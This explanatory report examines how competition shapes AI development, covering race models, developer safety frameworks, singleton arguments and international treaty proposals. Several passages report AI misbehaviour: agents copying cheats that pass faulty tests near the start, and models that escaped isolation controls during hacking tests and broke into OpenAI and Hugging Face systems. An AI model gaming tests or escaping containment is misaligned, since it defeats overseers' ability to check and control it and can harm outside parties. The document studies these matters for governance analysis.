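Suppose ten agents in a group of a hundred cheat. If the other ninety read their code and copy the trick, cheating spreads by imitation, which changes how existing agents behave. Selection could spread cheating even if no agent saw another's code. Suppose the operator makes three copies of each agent that passes the tests and one copy of each that fails. If only the cheaters pass, the next round has 30 cheaters and 90 honest agents, and the round after that has 90 of each. Cheating has risen from 10 to 50 percent without any agent changing its behaviour.

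Vaid's agents imitated one another. The models stayed the same, and an agent that cheated didn't get more copies. One could say that selection acted on the trick, since solutions varied, agents copied some of them, and the accepted ones spread fastest. Hendrycks's definition allows this because it counts imitation as retention. But agents didn't retain the habit well. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

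Hiding a cheat from other agents might keep them from imitating it, but it would not stop the cheat from spreading if an operator keeps copying whichever agents pass a faulty test.

El and Zou's method is closer to selection because the audience chose between variants and training made the choice permanent. But the audience chose between messages, not competing populations of models, and the researchers trained each model on the results only once. A company would combine the two processes if it trained its next model on its current agents' accepted work. A trick that spread through a team in an afternoon could then become part of every later copy. Vaid considers it an open question whether this would cause lasting misbehavior in models.

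Neither experiment shows what AI systems would come to value after many generations of competition. A model that exaggerates because audiences reward exaggeration might stop as soon as they reward accuracy. Researchers could investigate this by having several developers train a series of models, each time giving more computing power to the developers whose products sold best. They could then test whether the final models still deceived people on tasks where deception no longer brought any advantage.

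## Does a race between developers make them cut safety?

Selection needs many rounds to change a population of AI systems. But if the first very powerful AI could decide the future, competition might do damage in a single round, because developers would have a reason to skip safety work to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of such a race.

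### Two teams and one prize

The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning how good it is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and µ.
- µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, skill can be worth up to 10 points, while dropping every precaution gains a team only 1.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
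- *e* is enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0 it doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

Suppose that there are two teams, that neither knows its own capability or the other's, and that both choose the same *s*. Each then wins half the time. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*, so the cut gains it ε*es*/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/2. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

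*es*/µ = 1/2, so *s* = µ/(2*e*)

If µ is 1.5 and *e* is 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. Complete safety would raise each team's expected value from 0.375 to 0.5, but each would then gain by cutting safety a little. If *e* falls to 0.5, neither team gains by cutting safety, so both choose complete safety.

### What the teams know about each other

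If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team can tell that it will probably lose. It therefore risks little by cutting safety, and stronger teams have to allow for this. With two teams and *e* at 1, each team's best choice is a safety level equal to half its capability. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 1 when µ is 1.5. Its safety level therefore averages one half, and the average chance of disaster doubles to 50 percent.

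If everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry about the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.9. The runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.7, and if *e* is 1 it would rather do that than lose. The leader can discourage this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it is its lead divided by *e*.

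The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1.5:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Armstrong and colleagues show that the danger is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. It also falls when there is less enmity between teams (a lower *e*) or when skill matters more (a higher µ). Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. If µ is 5 and *e* is 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster in that case is 3 percent with two teams but 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams cut safety and the best of five teams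 is rarely weak.

The result about ignorance depends heavily on the rule that the higher score always wins, however small the lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager model a race in which luck also affects who wins. Competitors who learn that they are far apart relax, while those who learn that they are close race harder. Openness becomes more likely to help as small leads matter less.

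In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how speed and information affect the danger of a race. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most or all mental work at least as well as people. Kreps thinks states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period in which nobody knows what rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, and that companies are already cutting corners.

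The model also leaves out any harm that losing teams cause. If an AI still in testing can break out and damage other people's computers, every team's precautions matter, and each team may be tempted to leave the expensive ones to others.

### Why a firm might race towards something it fears

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can't stay out of the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn ask whether firms would still take part if they expected AGI to do them more harm than good.

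In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the industry's resources are split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

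Suppose a firm values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000, and AGI has a 20 percent chance of being catastrophic. Building it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, so the firm would prefer that nobody build it. But if a rival will build it anyway, staying out is worth −200. Joining with an even chance of winning is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 200 = −160, so the firm joins. This assumes that joining doesn't make the race more dangerous. If joining raised the chance of catastrophe to 24 percent, the firm would do better staying out.

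In this model, limits on computing power might help or hurt, depending on the number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are only a few firms, because each can do more safety work, but more dangerous when there are many. The claim that more firms increase the risk assumes that they share a fixed pool of resources, but a real newcomer might bring in new investors.

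Tan also finds in *The Suicide Region* that a shared risk of ruin doesn't stop rivals from racing. Tan expects smaller disasters to do little to stop them too, unless developers have to bear the losses from ruin themselves.

### When caution is stable

Two countries might be able to develop AI carefully if each expected the other to do so. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND. If either country accelerates, the added danger harms both.

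As an illustration, let coming first be worth 100 and coming second 20, and give a country that accelerates alone a 70 percent chance of coming first. One country's expected payoff is then:

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It alone accelerates | 66 | 46 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With a shared loss of 10 points, the country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With a loss of 30, it should accelerate only if it expects its rival to. Caution is then stable, but it depends on trust and some way of checking what the rival is doing. The switch happens at a loss of 16, which equals the gain from accelerating (a 20-percentage-point higher chance of winning times the 80-point difference between first and second place).

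Abraham and colleagues acknowledge another important assumption, that a second country's acceleration adds no danger. Suppose instead that the harm is 30 if one country accelerates and 60 if both do. A country whose rival accelerates would then get 0 by accelerating too and 14 by staying careful. Staying careful would be its best choice whatever its rival did, so two sensible countries wouldn't race.

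Whether the race between AI developers is a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how dangerous people think the race is. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimates. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

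*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a harsher game. Cooperation would bring the United States and China the most economic growth, but each does best by sabotaging the other. The prospect of powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike all make this worse. Cooperation could become attractive once Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. Like Abraham and colleagues, Root treats each country as a single player, which leaves out companies that might race even if their governments wanted them to slow down.

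### When safety pays

The models of developers assume that safety work slows a developer down, but some of it also makes a better product. A company whose AI deletes a customer's payroll records will probably lose the customer. Boudry and Friederich pointed out that airlines became safer while competing for passengers. Abraham and colleagues concede that acceleration could cause minor accidents and a public backlash, and that the hasty developer might lose its lead as a result. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race would push every team towards more safety if cutting safety lowered a team's score.

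Liability can also give a developer a reason to avoid harming people who aren't its customers, but only up to a point. A company worth $1 trillion has no more to lose from causing $50 trillion of damage than from causing $1 trillion, because either would bankrupt it, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability and reputation therefore work best against harms that are common, easy to trace and small enough for the company to survive.

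A careful company can also raise standards for everyone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how companies' voluntary safety frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In the collection with Kreps and Brundage, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that companies could profit from accepting common standards that separate military from civilian AI. Governments might pay more for products that meet the standards, and companies that refuse could lose valuable markets.

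Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain by promising to go slowly, because its rivals then feel less pressure and slow down too. This works only if the rivals believe the promise and care more about the reduced pressure than about the chance to overtake. In 2026 Anthropic decided it could no longer make such a promise alone.

### What happens to the rules if a rival ignores them?

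OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains the clearest permission to weaken safeguards. If another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

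These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its standards secretly or without limit, but they still let it lower them in response to the least careful developer. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, OpenAI could more easily argue that a second one would add little risk. If the rival then weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could repeat the argument and still be more protective than the rival.

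Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* debated whether the company had ever meant the promise to be unconditional.

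In July 2026 the company published Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. For its most capable future models, some commitments depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
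|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon match its highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and to delay if necessary |
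| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Unlike OpenAI's clause, this table doesn't describe lowering an existing safeguard. But it omits a close race against a careless rival, where Armstrong and colleagues found some of the greatest danger. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" a pause.

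Anthropic reasons that if it stopped and others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research. This is good evidence that competition changed what a company promised, but weaker evidence that it changed the company's safety work, since Anthropic also says the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

### OpenAI's pauses

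OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important work in 2026, despite having strong competitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company announced in August that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and put its largest training run on hold. It acknowledged that nobody had been monitoring a model that had escaped.

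The breach had happened during tests of the models' hacking ability, with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which nobody had told them to target.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. This pause covered both training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI said that pausing had a competitive downside and that a developer holding back alone can fall behind.

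These pauses count against the claim that no developer can ever slow down alone, and against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters won't interrupt the race. But they were short and followed security failures that could have damaged OpenAI's own business, so they don't show that the company would stop for months over a danger mainly to other people.

The new monitoring uses about 20 percent extra computing power, and OpenAI requires it for its most capable training runs. With a fixed computing budget, each of those runs gets about 17 percent less training. As with the keepers and droppers, this repeated loss may matter more than the two-week pause, unless rivals adopt something similar.

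OpenAI's written rules also had some effect. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* rated OpenAI's Astra model "Critical" for hacking ability and said it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had never given a model that rating before. The company was still using its April 2025 framework, which included the competitor clause, although it had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the report is right, the company could have moved the work elsewhere or done less of it.

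### Holding back a release

Suppose two competing developers each build a model that they don't know how to make safe, and neither dares to release it. A race could cause this, because each would have put its effort into speed. But it could also happen to a company with no rivals if making AI powerful is easier than making it safe.

Both developers could keep racing even if they held back their models. Each could use its unreleased model to write code and design the next one, but customers and outside researchers would have no chance to find the unreleased model's faults.

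### Pressure, ambition or error?

A developer could neglect safety because it fears a rival, because its leaders want to build something extraordinary, or because its engineers made a mistake. These explanations predict different behaviour when the competition changes.

If a company usually tests its models for twelve weeks but cuts this to six whenever a rival is about to release one, competition is probably responsible. If its leaders are merely ambitious, testing should be just as short when the company is far ahead. If the short testing is a mistake, it should be unrelated to what rivals do, and the company should correct it once someone notices, even if that is expensive.

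By this standard, Anthropic's change of policy is the clearest case of competitive pressure, because the company cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason and made some promises depend on it. The Hugging Face breach looks more like an error, since OpenAI stopped work and added monitoring afterwards. But a company in a hurry might also put off monitoring that takes a fifth more computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Several companies could have made the same mistake because they were all rushing, or because such models are hard to contain.

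A company's attitude to common rules is another clue to whether competition is making it cut safety. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm under competitive pressure has a selfish reason to want regulation, because rules that bind everyone let it spend more on safety without falling behind. A firm that only wants to build AGI quickly would oppose them. But a leading company might also support rules that mostly burden smaller rivals, so its support is stronger evidence of competitive pressure if the rules would slow its own work at least as much as theirs.

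A company's public statements can't prove that competition made it cut safety, because the company could be blaming its rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway. Internal records would be better evidence, especially if they showed that managers had considered a particular safeguard, estimated how many weeks it would take, and rejected it because a competitor was close.

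## Why did this argument lead to calls for a singleton or global coordination?

A company that cuts safety work because a rival is close might gladly accept a rule that slowed them both, but it has less reason to accept one that doesn't bind all its rivals. The same problem arises with anything else that companies can gain an advantage by giving up.

Suppose twenty countries of equal size all want to guarantee workers a weekly day off, but doing so lowers a country's annual growth from 3 percent to 2. If nineteen adopt the guarantee, the economy of the one that refuses will match those of the other nineteen combined after about 302 years. If sixteen adopt it and four refuse, the four will catch up with the sixteen after about 142 years. Recruiting more countries delays this, but the day off still covers a shrinking share of the world economy.

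This reasoning led several writers to conclude that a value that puts its holders at a disadvantage is safe only under a rule that binds every competitor. Some also concluded that only a power without rivals could enforce such a rule. The example doesn't support the second conclusion, because the nineteen could tax trade with the twentieth until its growth slowed to their 2 percent a year. They would have to be strong enough to hurt it and patient enough to keep the tax in place for centuries, but they wouldn't have to govern it. The argument requires only that nobody gains by staying outside the rule, and people who accept the argument disagree about how much central power that takes.

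### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom listed four problems that a singleton could solve but many independent powers might not. Arms races waste resources even when they don't end in war. Space colonists might burn up most of the resources they reach, as in Hanson's model. One state or small group might get a decisive lead in technology and take nearly everything, whereas a singleton set up beforehand could share the gains more fairly. Finally, evolution might have terrible results, and a singleton could change which traits succeed. For example, it could tax minds that copy themselves without limit, so that those that dropped human values grew no faster than those that kept them.

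A singleton can take forms other than dictatorship. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, whose citizens pursue their own goals under common laws. A superintelligent machine could also act as a singleton and go almost unnoticed if it only kept the peace and enforced a few basic rules. Bostrom also counts a world in which every advanced culture has come to hold the same values.

His least centralised version is a moral code whose followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Suppose that following the code costs a country 2 percent of its income, and that good terms with every other country would be worth 10 percent. If a tenth of the world follows the code, joining brings in only about 1 percent, so few countries will join. Once more than a fifth follows it, joining brings in more than it costs, and each new member makes it more attractive to the rest. Members would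 still need a way to catch a country that enjoyed the benefits while secretly ignoring the code.

The concept of a singleton is so broad that two people can agree the world needs one and want different things. A good argument for a self-enforcing code doesn't by itself justify a world government, let alone a machine that nobody can switch off.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main evidence is that people have organised themselves into ever larger units, from bands to city-states to nations and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection might continue the trend, while cryptography might make central control harder. A catastrophe could build support for global coordination, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

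### The Gardener and Stalin

Alexander's Gardener, the all-powerful protector of human values in "Meditations on Moloch", is a singleton of the most centralised kind. In an essay on control and AI, Carlsmith points out that Alexander at first leaves open whether to risk another Stalin or stay stuck in multipolar traps, but by the end calls the Gardener "the only way" out. Carlsmith concludes that Alexander is willing to accept a substantial risk of another Stalin.

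Carlsmith finds a similar willingness in Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks someone will have to use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the specialised chips that AI runs on. He says he doesn't recommend this and means only to show roughly how much power the act would take. Carlsmith asks what else a person with that much power could do.

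Carlsmith thinks distrust leads both writers to this conclusion. If evolution, markets and other agents can't be relied on to produce anything good, taking control oneself starts to look like the only option. But an AI with different goals could reason the same way, and people would rightly fear it. Someone who objects to the AI only because it has the wrong goals has no general objection to seizing the world. Carlsmith thinks this view leaves out much of what people have learned from history, including the reasons for individual rights and for checks and balances.

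He shares much of the fear behind the Gardener and doesn't reject the idea outright. He distinguishes accepting power that came legitimately from setting out to become a dictator. He also says that the case for a Gardener depends on unsettled facts, such as how much of a disadvantage goodness is and how well minds smarter than ours would coordinate without a ruler.

### Competition as a problem for governance

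The same fear led Allan Dafoe to a much milder conclusion. In *AI Governance* (2020), he treats managing competition as a task for AI governance, alongside the technical work of making systems safe, in order to prevent both value erosion and unsafe races.

Coordination and technical safety work can partly replace each other. Developers under less competitive pressure have more time to make a system safe, and a safety method that takes little time or money makes a race less dangerous. Each can also make the other easier. For example, governments can agree on limits more easily if engineers find a way to check what a rival's AI is doing.

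Dafoe thinks people who picture a single superintelligence tend to overlook this kind of work. They look for a careless developer or a malicious user whom someone could have stopped. He compares AI to the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, tank warfare and climate change, though no one person was to blame. Preventing such harms means changing the conditions under which everyone acts.

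Dafoe regards international control of AI as one of the most important problems in the field, but he offers no blueprint. He predicts that any plan written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, and gives the atomic bomb as an example. H. G. Wells imagined such a weapon in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that it would need global control. But when governments tried this in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few negotiators. Dafoe therefore wants to train people who could advise governments when the moment comes.

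The essay does not call for a singleton. Dafoe lists stable global totalitarianism, along with value erosion, among the disasters that AI might cause.

### Three ways out

Assadi identifies three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack.

A world government could grow out of existing institutions, if countries gave them the power to use force, or it could come from conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of the world economy to about 15 percent. A similar leap by a country that already had 15 percent might take it to 95 percent, although several countries could also leap at once and leave the balance of power unchanged. A world government could restrain competition, but its leaders might not try. Even a world government that lasted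 a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life.

Separate powers can sometimes coordinate without a ruler. Assadi cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced this themselves, which was presumably easier because anyone who stayed too long would meet the fisher whose turn it was. Alexander's fish farmers have a harder problem, because one farm's waste does only a dollar's worth of damage to each neighbour.

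States have managed something similar at least once, when they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Assadi describes two ways that might help them cooperate more often. Countries could pay a large deposit when they sign a treaty and lose it if they cheat. Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", machines designed to enforce an agreement even if either side later changed its mind.

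But each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the machine. In 2015 a programming contest asked for software that would appear to verify nuclear disarmament honestly while helping one side cheat. The winning entry let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

The third escape is the one that protected the Andaman islanders. If defence were strong enough, each group could keep its costly values and ignore everyone else. Assadi mentions that the expansion of the universe will eventually put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach. That will take tens of billions of years, and a group that wanted to keep its values would have to stay competitive until then, as Shulman's patient Eudaimonians try to do.

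### A minimum probability

Assadi turns the three escapes into a way of estimating the danger. If competition will decide the future unless at least one of them arrives, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose someone thinks the three will fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The chance that none arrives is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336, or about 34 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance that people die out or lose control to AI systems before any of this matters, the figure falls to about 27 percent.

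Assadi wants to show how confident a person must be to dismiss the problem, and doesn't defend any particular numbers. To put the chance that all three escapes fail below 1 percent, someone who considers them equally promising would have to give each about a 79 percent chance of working, even after assuming that the earlier ones had failed.

The 34 percent minimum assumes that there is no fourth way to escape competition. Someone who thought competition had only a 70 percent chance of deciding the future after all three had failed should lower the minimum to about 24 percent. Assadi also leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be, so the figure is not the probability of a disaster.

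He also warns that a large risk may be a poor thing to work on if even the best realistic effort would barely reduce it, for example from 34 percent to 33. The argument gives some reason to expect such a small reduction, since it holds that competition has shaped history more than anyone's decisions have. A person convinced by the story of farming should wonder why a treaty would succeed now, when no one in the Stone Age could even have tried one. Assadi answers that modern technology makes global coordination possible for the first time, but this doesn't make it likely.

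### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed recent proposal to bind every competitor comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

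They measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, including the runs needed to recreate some models that companies had already released for public download by 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

To enforce this, the coalition would track down existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory and inspect how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a developer would need less than half a percent of the original amount, and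 inspectors would have to watch far smaller groups of chips.

They apply the logic of the twenty countries to outsiders. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. So the coalition would deny chips to countries that refused to join, then impose sanctions, and then use whatever other means its members chose to disrupt a dangerous project.

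Such a coalition would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because its members would keep their own armies, taxes and borders and could still leave. But it would claim worldwide authority over one field. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and most other countries would have little say in a rule that applied to them.

Scher and colleagues mainly fear that misaligned AI will kill everyone, so their case for a halt doesn't depend on value erosion. They use the competition argument to explain why developers who share that fear keep racing and why a partial halt would fail. Their treaty would do little about the slower process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Companies could keep using the AI they already had, including to replace workers, and would still lose business if they moved more slowly than their rivals. A long halt might give governments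 time to deal with this, but they would also need other rules.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such a treaty, and suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures.

### The declarations of November 2026

Governments came closer to those first steps on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including those of France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

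The developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, but didn't agree on when they would have to use those shutdown methods. They also promised to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All the signatories committed to following safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, so a country with weak standards could easily keep the promise. Stanciuc reports that there are no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

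Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about accidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed shared minimum standards for the most advanced systems and shared ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he thought people trusted because governments held the makers to account.

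On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain hopes to secure agreement on it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public and is kept from bad actors. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight at home.

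These proposals differ most in what they would do to a competitor that refused to take part:

| Proposal | Who would have to comply | What would happen to a competitor that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Coalition members, and in practice everyone else | No access to chips, then sanctions and possibly stronger action |
| Paris Call | Only its signatories | Nothing |
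| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Not yet decided |
| UN framework | UN member states, if they agree | Not yet decided |

None of the three official efforts binds an unwilling competitor. Developers that haven't joined the Paris Call can ignore it, and even those that have can keep racing without breaking their promises. It is also unclear whether the missing powers want more than this. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes a September agreement between President Donald Trump and American technology executives that relied mainly on self-regulation. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

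The declarations could still make a binding agreement easier to reach. States can't agree on a limit until they can measure what it limits, and the Paris signatories plan common tests and a shared public store of results. Reports of accidents might also change what governments are willing to accept. But the Paris text is about misuse and loss of control and doesn't address how to preserve values that put a competitor at a disadvantage, so it is poor evidence that the older argument about selection has persuaded governments.

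### All the eggs in one basket

In the paper that argued for a singleton, Bostrom also gave the main objection to it, which is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad. A state that ruins its economy can fall behind its neighbours. Its people can leave, ideas can come in from abroad, and reformers can point to better-run countries. A bad world government would not face these pressures because there would be no countries outside it.

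Suppose any government has a 10 percent chance of becoming a tyranny. On average, one in ten people will live under tyranny, whether there are ten separate states or one world state. But with one world state, there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will, compared with one in ten billion if there are ten independent states. If only one of the ten becomes a tyranny, people in the other nine can still shelter refugees and show that life could be different.

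The comparison becomes less favorable to a singleton over longer periods because the risk of tyranny accumulates. If a world government had only a 0.1 percent chance each year of turning into a tyranny that nobody could remove, the chance of this happening within a thousand years would be about 63 percent. This counts against a permanent ruler for the same reason that value erosion is frightening, which is that small repeated losses add up.

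Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's explanation of why such a tyranny might last. Ordinary dictators have to allow some new technology to keep up with other countries, even though it can threaten their rule. With no other countries to keep up with, a global dictator could protect the regime by forbidding all change, which is much easier than working out which changes are dangerous.

Even a well-meaning singleton could preserve mistakes, because the machines that kept values from drifting could also keep them from improving. A world government founded in 1700, for example, might have protected slavery along with everything else its leaders valued.

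Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies inside it, so that people could compare and move between them. This would help as long as the people in charge wanted it to. In response to the charge of tyranny, Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their treaty's power to track chips and researchers, but they think the present race is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

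That comparison is persuasive if the race would produce one obedient superintelligence far ahead of all others, but weaker if several developers would reach superintelligence at about the same time, as they have kept pace with one another so far. The treaty's members could also end it once they agreed that superintelligence was safe, whereas a Gardener is designed never to lose power. A temporary halt with several governments watching one another carries less risk of a permanent mistake. For similar reasons, Assadi suggests that coordination between separate powers may be more promising than a world government.

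### Who would replace a decaying world government?

Bostrom cites Hanson's model of space colonisation as a reason to want a singleton, but Hanson opposes one. He argues that only competition between the largest organisations has so far reliably protected the world from their decay. Assadi summarises the worry as "rot", the apparent tendency of animals, companies, software and legal systems to get worse with age. When a company decays, others take its customers, but a world government would have no rival to replace it. Hanson adds that it might forbid people to settle distant planets because it couldn't control them there.

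Hanson also thinks Alexander exaggerates what competition destroys. Life has evolved through competition for about four billion years, and he thinks most of the animals with brains that resulted had lives worth living. He expects his descendants to have somewhat different values and can accept that. In his view, putting one AI in charge of everything would make sense only if people were nearly certain that every other future was worthless. He would rather test solutions on a small scale and let others copy the ones that work.

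Some forms of coordination can be tried on a small scale first. If one lake's fish farmers set up a court and grew richer, farmers on other lakes could copy them. But a country can't test a worldwide ban on superintelligence this way, because the ban works only if it covers everyone.

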